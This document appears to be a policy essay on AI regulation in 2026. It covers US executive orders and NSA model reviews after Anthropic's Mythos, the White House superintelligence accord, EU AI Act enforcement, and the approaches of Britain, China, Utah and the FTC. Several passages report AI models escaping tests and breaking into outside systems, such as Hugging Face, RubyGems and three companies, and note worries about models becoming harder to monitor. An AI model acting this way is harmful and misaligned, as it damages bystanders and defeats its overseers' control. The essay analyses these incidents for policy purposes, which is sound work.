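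Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. Bessent said afterwards that some banks were better at cybersecurity than others and that he wanted to discuss best practice with them (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). This was an ordinary response, in which officials used their existing relationships to warn the likely victims, much as supporters of resilience recommend. But the banks had time to prepare only because Anthropic had chosen to limit access to Mythos, although no law would have stopped it from selling the model to everyone on the first day.

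Some of Trump's allies then proposed a process for checking powerful models and giving trusted security experts early access to them. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May in front of technology executives, but cancelled the ceremony a few hours before. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who has advised Senate Democrats, blamed competing factions within the administration. She thought it reasonable to test the most capable models before release, but saw a real risk that slow reviews would hold back innovation.

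Trump signed an order privately on 2 June. Accounts differ on how much the text had changed in the preceding 12 days. BGR calls the signed version scaled back, and R&D World notes that the review period had fallen from 90 days to 30. Pompilio (2026) found in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the text was nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May. These accounts are compatible if the biggest cuts came before that draft leaked.

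### What the June order does

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is mostly about defending computer systems. Its main tasks and deadlines are as follows.

| Task | Lead agency | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the defences of civilian federal systems, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools | Homeland Security | 30 days |
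| Set up a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes | Treasury | 30 days |
| Look for existing grant money to support AI tools that detect flaws | Office of Management and Budget | 30 days |
| Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 60 days |
| Create a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary scheme for early access | Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Homeland Security | 60 days |

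The early-access scheme applies to a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability exceeds a threshold in the classified test. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A developer may ask whether a model it is building is covered, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The attorney general must also prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

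Kapoor and Narayanan had complained in May that the federal government was doing little to build resilience, and the order's defensive measures are close to what they wanted. But the order provides no new money, so a rural hospital might get a useful tool without the staff to run it. It also leaves out the legal protection for outside safety researchers that both sides of the debate support.

The threshold depends only on hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or speed up AI research, would escape review if it were bad at hacking. This gap matters less than it seems to, because the most capable models tend to be good at many things. But it means officials had prepared for the danger they had just seen. The White House defended the narrow scope, saying that oversight of all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

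Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction but worried that nobody outside government knew how the NSA would choose models or partners. Londoño thought the government could use that much discretion to "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed the order, but said the administration had belatedly discovered that it needed to rebuild what it had dismantled in its first year.

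### Extraordinary powers against Anthropic

Londoño had reason to worry. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk. Congress created that power to let the armed forces exclude suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage or tamper with, and the Pentagon used it against an American company in a dispute over contract terms.

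The Pentagon had a reasonable concern. A commander who relies on a model needs to know that its maker will not withhold it during an operation, and voters can hold elected officials, but not a company's managers, responsible for how the armed forces act. But the ordinary remedy is to buy from a competitor. A security designation goes further, because it can drive away other customers who do business with the Pentagon. The designation also had little to do with how dangerous AI is. A government could hold either view of AI and still see that it was poorly suited to a disagreement about permitted uses.

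On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed his voluntary scheme, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos meant for the public. This included foreign nationals living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Trump's rejection of compulsory licensing applied only to one section of the June order, so it did not prevent the department from using export-control law.

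Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned officials about jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. In late June the government let about 100 organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, noted that the government had still not explained the controls.

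This episode is harder to judge than the designation. If a jailbreak gave strangers the power to attack hospitals and banks, officials were right to act within hours, and export law may have been the fastest tool they had. But nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. Taken literally, the directive would have left an American criminal with access while cutting off a Canadian engineer working on the safeguards. It also had all three marks of an extraordinary intervention, since officials acted before anyone had shown harm, burdened law-abiding customers, and used a private letter. Without a public explanation, neither other developers nor Congress can tell whether the danger justified the directive.

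### A voluntary scheme that companies may not feel free to refuse

In July a White House official told CNBC that the government did not approve or reject releases and that companies still decided when to launch their models. But according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, CNBC described plans that same week that could give the White House a decisive say over which organisations received the most advanced models first. OpenAI had already said it would restrict its new models to trusted partners in response to government requests.

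The administration completed the review process in August but kept its rules classified. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, says that the process exempts open-weight models and limits developers' own staff from using a new model during the 30-day review. If so, this is a rare federal measure affecting how AI is used inside an AI company, where AI-assisted research takes place. In December, VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime".

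Both descriptions could be accurate. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for 18 days has a strong reason to agree to a voluntary request. Officials have a good reason to keep the test secret, because publishing it would show attackers which skills matter and let developers train models to score just below the threshold. They have less reason to hide how many models they have delayed or how a company can appeal, and under an open licensing system companies would at least know the rules.

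The exemption for open-weight models seems odd if the aim is to control dangerous capabilities, since they are the only models that nobody can recall. But the United States cannot make Chinese developers submit to review, and strict American rules might drive users to Chinese models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on independent tests. Sacks called this worrying and warned that too much bureaucracy could make the United States lose its lead.

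### The argument over slowing down

In September 2026 Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September, and the heads of several rival companies backed it. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Trump responded on 14 September by asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

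Trump's suspicion has some basis. Established companies sometimes ask for regulation because they can afford to comply and new competitors cannot, and a warning that a product could end the world also advertises how powerful it is. Sacks made a related point more sympathetically. He supported the executives' warnings and the idea of a slowdown, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". They would answer that a company that slows down alone loses customers and investors to one that doesn't, which is why they want a common rule. The executives' motives are also weak evidence of whether they are right. Coxon had just given up his job at one of these companies.

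Competition with China was the administration's main reason for refusing. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told CNBC that other countries would keep developing AI during an American pause and that no American should think a pause was a good strategy (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). Supporters of an international agreement accept much of this, which is why their plans include China. Growth was another reason, because Trump sees the AI industry as driving the economy and the stock market, and a slowdown would have threatened both shortly before an election.

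The administration's trade policy is in tension with its argument about China. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are used to train and run AI models, to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. If a month of safety review endangers the American lead, selling China several hundred thousand advanced chips would seem to endanger it more, though officials could argue that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers.

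### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed that companies building frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Staff monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They also make sure that models do not break into other systems.
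- A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and hears from both the internal team and the outside auditor.

Banks organise their risk controls similarly, but they also answer to government examiners who can penalise them, while the accord sets no penalty. It also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could both comply while checking different things. Several executives, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

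Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the document only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that the accord mentions possible future laws, so a tougher system remains possible. It also describes a New York Times report, published the same day, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The best-known case was the Hugging Face break-in. Internal checks are of limited use if executives can ignore the findings, and the accord relies on a company's own board to prevent this.

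Self-policing is less demanding than the ordinary regulation of carmakers, which must recall dangerous vehicles even if they don't want to. The accord therefore falls short of both what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend and what their opponents want. Still, if the companies do hire auditors and publish standards, Congress could later make the best standards compulsory, and it would have some experience to draw on.

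Trump chose this light approach on the same day he ordered agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". He said the technology was bigger than the Industrial Revolution and "far bigger than the internet", according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. The new name was mainly an attempt to improve AI's image, though his description, taken at face value, goes much further than the normal technology view and would seem to call for stronger rules. Hindustan Times linked the name to public anger over jobs and electricity prices, and cited a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% would oppose a data centre in their community. The order also describes AI as amplifying human ingenuity, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of AI as a tool.

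A few days later Trump put Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which was already investigating AI companies, and the Pentagon's research chief. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, so its findings should appear in early 2027. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, and his group is unlikely to recommend a general slowdown. But an intelligence chief is well placed to notice if foreign spies steal a model's weights, which a trade or science official might miss.

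### The election and the cryptography request

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The poll does not show which policy these voters wanted, since someone angry about a data centre's electricity use may have no opinion on superintelligence. Democratic leaders have promised to investigate AI companies and chip sales to China, and members of both parties have drafted safety bills.

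Trump can veto those bills. To override him, the Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate, if every member votes and no Democrat defects. So a new AI law will probably need either his consent or a serious split among Republicans. States may act sooner. Democrats took full control of six more state governments, which makes a clash with the December 2025 order more likely.

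The executive branch, meanwhile, had privately moved towards restriction. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, the scrambling that keeps messages and payments private. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China might steal it. It is unclear whether they all did. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a somewhat narrower request that let small teams continue if they coordinated closely with the agency.

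These talks had begun in the summer, so officials were already worried about one dangerous capability when Trump dismissed the larger fear as a hoax. He did not strictly contradict them, since a person can doubt that AI will destroy the world and still worry that it will expose bank records. But the request assumes that waiting for harm would be a mistake, which is the central idea of the distinct-response view.

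It is also one of the better arguments for a temporary restriction. The danger was specific, the companies had reported it, and defenders could use the time to switch to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. That encryption already exists, and Anthropic and OpenAI say their discoveries do not affect it. The NSA issued a public warning and told companies how to switch. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but said there was no immediate danger. Critics can reasonably point out that the NSA also breaks codes, so it might benefit from knowing about a weakness that others do not. Its public warning eases that concern, though outsiders cannot tell how much the agency is holding back.

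### Which errors does the record show?

The administration neglected preparation until April 2026. When Mythos arrived, the government had no agreed way to test such a model or give defenders early access. It is less certain whether officials also neglected a grave danger. The government now takes hacking seriously but gives much less attention to loss of control, where the main public commitment is an accord that companies can break without penalty. This is neglect on a huge scale if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, but if Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is right, there is still time to write proper rules.

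The supply chain designation is the clearest case of the government taking an extraordinary measure it did not need, because an ordinary remedy was available and the dispute was not about a catastrophe. The June export directive may be another case, depending on how serious the jailbreak was, but the officials who know have not said.

The federal government has written so little ordinary regulation of advanced AI that it has had little chance to regulate the wrong thing. The closest example is the hacking threshold, which could prove too narrow if the next dangerous capability is in biology, although officials could add another test fairly quickly.

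It is too early to say whether the government's restrictions will prevent the dangers they target. The model reviews are especially hard to assess because secrecy keeps outsiders from knowing whether a delayed model was a threat or merely a useful product. The cryptography request will be easier to judge. It will have worked if banks, websites and government agencies replace their vulnerable encryption before someone else makes the same discovery, and failed if a foreign laboratory makes it before they finish.

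## What happens when ordinary rules are applied to general-purpose AI?

The American federal government has written few ordinary rules for advanced AI, so it is easier to see how such rules work in Europe. The European Union's 2024 AI Act treats AI largely as a product, and product law usually starts from what a product is for. The maker of a heart monitor tells the regulator that the device detects irregular heartbeats, and the regulator asks for evidence that it does so safely. Regulators can't start this way with a general-purpose model, because the same model might write a bedtime story, draft a contract and look for flaws in a bank's software.

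*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that regulators lose a clear test when they move from task-specific to general-purpose AI. A bank might use a task-specific system to predict which borrowers will repay. Its developers train it on some past loans and check its predictions against whether the other borrowers repaid. The test has an obvious target, covers the situations the bank cares about, and should give a second evaluator the same answer. Developers train a language model mainly to predict words, so there is no single outcome to check. Evaluators instead test broad abilities such as reasoning, and the scores are often a poor guide to how the model will do in a particular job, especially after a customer has adapted it.

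Responsibility is also harder to assign. Courts are reluctant to hold a company liable for harm it could not foresee, which is why telephone makers are not liable for crimes planned by phone. The supplier of a component is usually liable only if the component was defective or the supplier helped to build it into the product. This rule works only if a court can tell the component from the finished product. Once a customer has trained a model further on its own data, nobody can cleanly separate the customer's work from the developer's.

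### Rules about technologies and rules about effects

Technology-neutral law governs an activity or its consequences, whatever tools people use. For example, fraud is illegal whether the fraudster writes a letter or uses a chatbot. Technology-specific law governs a particular technical method or design, such as AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing.

European law on genetically modified crops shows how a technology-specific rule can miss its target. According to Wang and colleagues, the law focused on recombinant DNA technology, which lets scientists insert chosen genes into a plant. Seed producers responded by switching to mutagenesis, in which chemicals or radiation cause random genetic changes, and still got crops with commercially useful traits. These crops may be as risky as the regulated ones, or riskier, so the law covered too little. A rule like this also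 covers too much if it burdens a recombinant crop that is no more dangerous than an ordinary one. Computing thresholds can have both faults, since they might include a harmless climate model and leave out a small program that spreads misinformation.

Technology-neutral law has problems of its own. A fraud law is usually enforced after the victim has lost the money, and it may impose no duties on the company whose model wrote the emails. Technology-neutral rules can also be too broad. If a state required a medical licence from anyone who offers health information, the rule would cover a chatbot that explains the label on a bottle of aspirin.

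Wang and colleagues recommend regulating the uses and effects of AI in most cases. They accept technology-specific rules only as a last resort, when technology-neutral rules are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweigh its costs. They cite nuclear safety as a precedent, because nobody can undo a meltdown, and suggest that catastrophic risks from AI may justify similar treatment.

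These conditions do not settle the dispute between the normal technology view and the distinct-response view, because the two sides disagree about what is plausible. But the condition about costs is useful even to people who disagree about the danger. If a threshold catches the wrong model, requiring the company to test it and report the results does little damage, while banning it does much more.

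### How the AI Act works

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal sorted AI by use, with stricter duties for riskier uses. Legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, so the finished law regulates both uses of AI and the models themselves.

| Part of the Act | What it covers | Main duties | Position in early December 2026 |
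|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring, for example | Nobody may sell or use such systems | In force, with two new bans since 2 December |
| High-risk uses | Hiring, education, credit checks, policing | Manage risks, keep records, provide human oversight | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products | AI in medical devices and some other regulated goods | The same | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
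| Transparency | Chatbots and deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | The models behind products such as chatbots | Document the model, respect copyright, summarise the training data | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Models with "systemic risk" | The most capable general-purpose models | Also assess and reduce grave risks, and report serious incidents | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

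The Act imposes few duties on most other AI, such as spam filters. Its rules for general-purpose models apply regardless of a model's purpose. Developers must consider grave risks, including loss of control. The Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to correct problems. It can also fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

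A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

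### The computing threshold

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations (6 × 100 billion × 17 trillion), just over the threshold.

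This measure is useful because a company can calculate it before training begins, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. But better methods keep changing what a given amount of computing can achieve. If a new method halves the computing needed for some dangerous ability, a developer could produce that ability and stay well below the threshold. The Act allows for this by using the threshold as a first filter and letting the Commission designate models below it that are just as capable or influential as those above it.

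Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the threshold was three years out of date and tens of models were likely to pass it within months. The Commission had not committed to changing it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption.

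Whether the threshold should rise depends on what it is meant to catch. If officials want to watch the few models at the frontier, they should raise it as the frontier moves. If they worry about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, raising it is a mistake, because that ability needs less computing power each year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. That is unfortunate, because officials need good criteria to identify a dangerous model that took little computing power to train.

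### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Act before most of it applied. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk uses by 16 months and those for high-risk products by 12. Its preamble gives three reasons: the technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

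The amendments also relaxed companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. Companies must now take measures to support that understanding but need not guarantee any particular level of it. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simpler quality management system. The amendments moved machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime to the separate law on machinery safety, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028.

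Another change concerns the term "safety component", which helps decide which AI in a product counts as high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce danger, so a feature that merely makes a machine more convenient does not qualify. The term still covers any part whose failure would put people in danger. This correction is sensible for a machine with a known purpose, but it would help little with a general-purpose model, whose maker may have no particular purpose in mind.

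The new bans suit such models better. They cover AI that produces sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company breaks the rule if it sells a system for this purpose. It also breaks the rule if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from its general image generator and it has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this, even if it built the generator for something else. The foreseeability test depends on someone having thought of the misuse, so it offers less protection against the unexpected abilities that worry Derek Thompson.

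Critics suspected that American pressure was behind the delay. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, notes that suspicion but defends the principle of changing rules as governments learn more. Late standards were a real problem, because a company cannot easily prove that it meets a requirement nobody has translated into technical terms. But the delay also means that someone whom faulty software rejects for a job in early 2027 will have to rely on older laws, such as those against discrimination.

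Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The EU is therefore enforcing its rules on models before its rules on most high-risk uses, the reverse of the order one would expect from the Act's original design.

### Too much regulation, or too little?

Businesses complain that the Act burdens harmless uses, and lawmakers partly accepted this when they amended it. But the complaint is easy to overstate. The Act exempts a system in a high-risk field if it does not pose a significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow clerical task. Software that reads scanned insurance forms could qualify. Its maker would still have to record why the exemption applies and register the system, though the amendments simplified registration. This is a minor task for a large insurer,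 but a small company may have to pay a lawyer to find out whether its system is exempt.

The AI Act is not supposed to interfere with research, but *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that it may apply to researchers who publish their code and models alongside a paper, as is normal in the field. The Act exempts a lot of free and open-source software, but not software in a banned or high-risk category.

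Other critics think the Act does too little about the gravest risks, and they can point to incidents from 2026. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Google later disclosed, in September, that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test. These models were still in testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, and people disagree about how far the exclusion goes.

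The Commission says a developer's duties last from the start of a model's large training run until the model's retirement. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the EU can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects its internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Four members of the European Parliament disagree, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act. They argue that the current rules do not cover research, testing or development.

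In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori offers an explanation for the confusion. He calls the EU AI Act "product legislation" because it relies on concepts such as placing a product on the market. A model that escapes from a test has affected the world without being placed on the market. The Act does cover testing in real-world conditions, but *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes this as temporary testing outside the laboratory with human participants and official approval, which hardly fits an accidental break-in.

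Both complaints come partly from the legal distinction between products that have been placed on the market and those that have not. An academic who publishes a modest model for colleagues may have placed it on the market, while a company that keeps a far more capable model to itself may not have. Release is a reasonable sign of risk for a toaster, which can't hurt the public until it leaves the factory, but a worse one for a model that can reach the internet from inside the laboratory.

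The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information in late August, before the argument had ended. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

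By late November the Commission had asked the two companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter to European leaders that complains that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. The letter calls for officials who can check those claims, such as how much computing power a company used. The complaint has some support, since EU officials have admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report on a May incident in which its models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service.

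Checking compliance requires staff. In July the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and the Commission wanted to add another 38. A report cited by Lawfare recommended at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The EU also depends on other governments for access to models. It took months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American export order, and an EU official conceded that this could happen again.

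Even a well-staffed office would find some of its powers awkward to use here. The power to withdraw a model from the European market doesn't help if the model was never offered there. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, adds that a company can say it has shut down the offending model and moved on to another. He suggests officials could require preventive measures, such as keeping a model off the internet until its developer has fixed a safety problem.

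The complaint about the gravest risks is more serious than the one about the burden on harmless uses, though it is mostly about gaps and enforcement, since the Act already requires developers to consider loss of control and few other laws do. Legislators have shown that they can reduce the burden on harmless uses within two years, but they might not get the chance to correct a mistake that leads to a catastrophe.

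### Britain and China

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Since 2022 its policy has been to let existing regulators govern AI where people use it, so the financial regulator deals with AI in banks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this approach to a period when officials worried mainly about bias. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane". The government accepted in 2021 that separate regulators might contradict one another or burden companies with overlapping rules.

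After ChatGPT appeared, Britain created the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to study the most capable models. The institute gives officials expertise that a banking or medical regulator is unlikely to have, but it relies on companies' cooperation and cannot block a release or make a company act on a danger it finds. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate frontier AI development but had not done so by July 2025. Ritchie and colleagues recommend a flexible regulator for the most advanced developers.

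China regulates earlier in a product's life, with a different aim. Under its 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, companies must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator if their services are open to the public and could influence opinion. The services must uphold "core socialist values". Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Under technical guidance from 2024, a model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it is not supposed to answer and no more than 5% of those it is.

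These rules show that a government can check general-purpose models before the public gets them, and can test for excessive caution as well as unwanted answers. But a model could pass by avoiding political topics and still be good at hacking. The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so two very different governments have similar exemptions for laboratory work.

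### Two American examples

Utah has turned a flexible technology into a product with a fixed use. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in Becker's Hospital Review. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and then checks a sample each week.

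This works because regulators know what a good prescription looks like and can stop the pilot if they see bad ones. But an error that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 60% chance of never appearing among the first 500. That is acceptable for an acne cream but would not be for a heart drug, so Utah would need many more patients at each stage if it extended the scheme to riskier medicines. It also helps that failures are independent, since one patient's rash does not cause another's, whereas one escaped model can attack many companies.

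The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, is using a technology-neutral law to investigate frontier AI developers. The law has long allowed it to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

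The old law let the FTC act without waiting for Congress or defining a frontier model, and it lets the agency compel people to answer. If a company told customers that its safeguards worked when it knew they did not, that could be deception whatever the product. But a law against deception gives companies a reason to promise less, and it does little to stop a company that is honest about taking a terrible risk. The power to punish unfair practices is broader, but the agency must show that consumers suffered, or are likely to suffer, substantial harm they could not reasonably avoid. It is unclear how well this requirement would fit a company such as Hugging Face, which was a bystander to someone else's test. Anthropic said the inquiry could force it to change how it designs its models, so even a vague law may influence safety, though companies will have to guess what the agency wants.

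### What falls outside ordinary rules?

Ordinary rules work best when people use AI for a purpose that a regulator already understands, such as lending, hiring or medicine. The people harmed can usually complain, a court can order compensation, and officials can tighten the rules before the next case. General-purpose models make these problems more complicated but still manageable because a bank, for example, remains responsible for its loans whichever model it uses.

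A model that an AI company uses only for its own research is much harder to cover, and even the AI Act's rules on models may not apply to it. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes models used purely for internal processes, as long as these processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that this exclusion covers a model that designs its successor, but the Commission could reply that the work is essential to a product because the successor will be one. Until a court decides, a developer can reasonably claim not to know what the law requires at the stage where recursive self-improvement would begin.

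Ordinary rules can address some grave dangers more easily because those dangers depend on more than an AI model. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Wang and colleagues want defences along the whole "risk chain" that leads to a harm. Rules on dangerous biological materials, for example, apply whether or not an attacker used AI. These rules would be less effective if AI found a way to make a pathogen from uncontrolled materials. A model that breaks out of a test through the internet leaves even fewer places to intervene, since it may not need anything that a supplier could refuse to sell.

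## What has happened when governments regulated new technologies too early or too late?

European legislators had to regulate AI before they knew what it would become. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his shorter statement of this point: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

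A technology gets harder to control as people build businesses and habits around it, which Collingridge called entrenchment. Once millions of engines need a certain fuel, for example, banning the fuel makes those engines unusable. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that later writers often cite the dilemma without engaging with his remedies. He advised governments to keep several technical options open and to prefer decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to correct. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure because they are hard to reverse. The data centres behind frontier AI have many of these features.

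Liebert and Schmidt (2010) note in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. Several laws that people remember as premature actually failed for other reasons.

### Restrictions that cost too much

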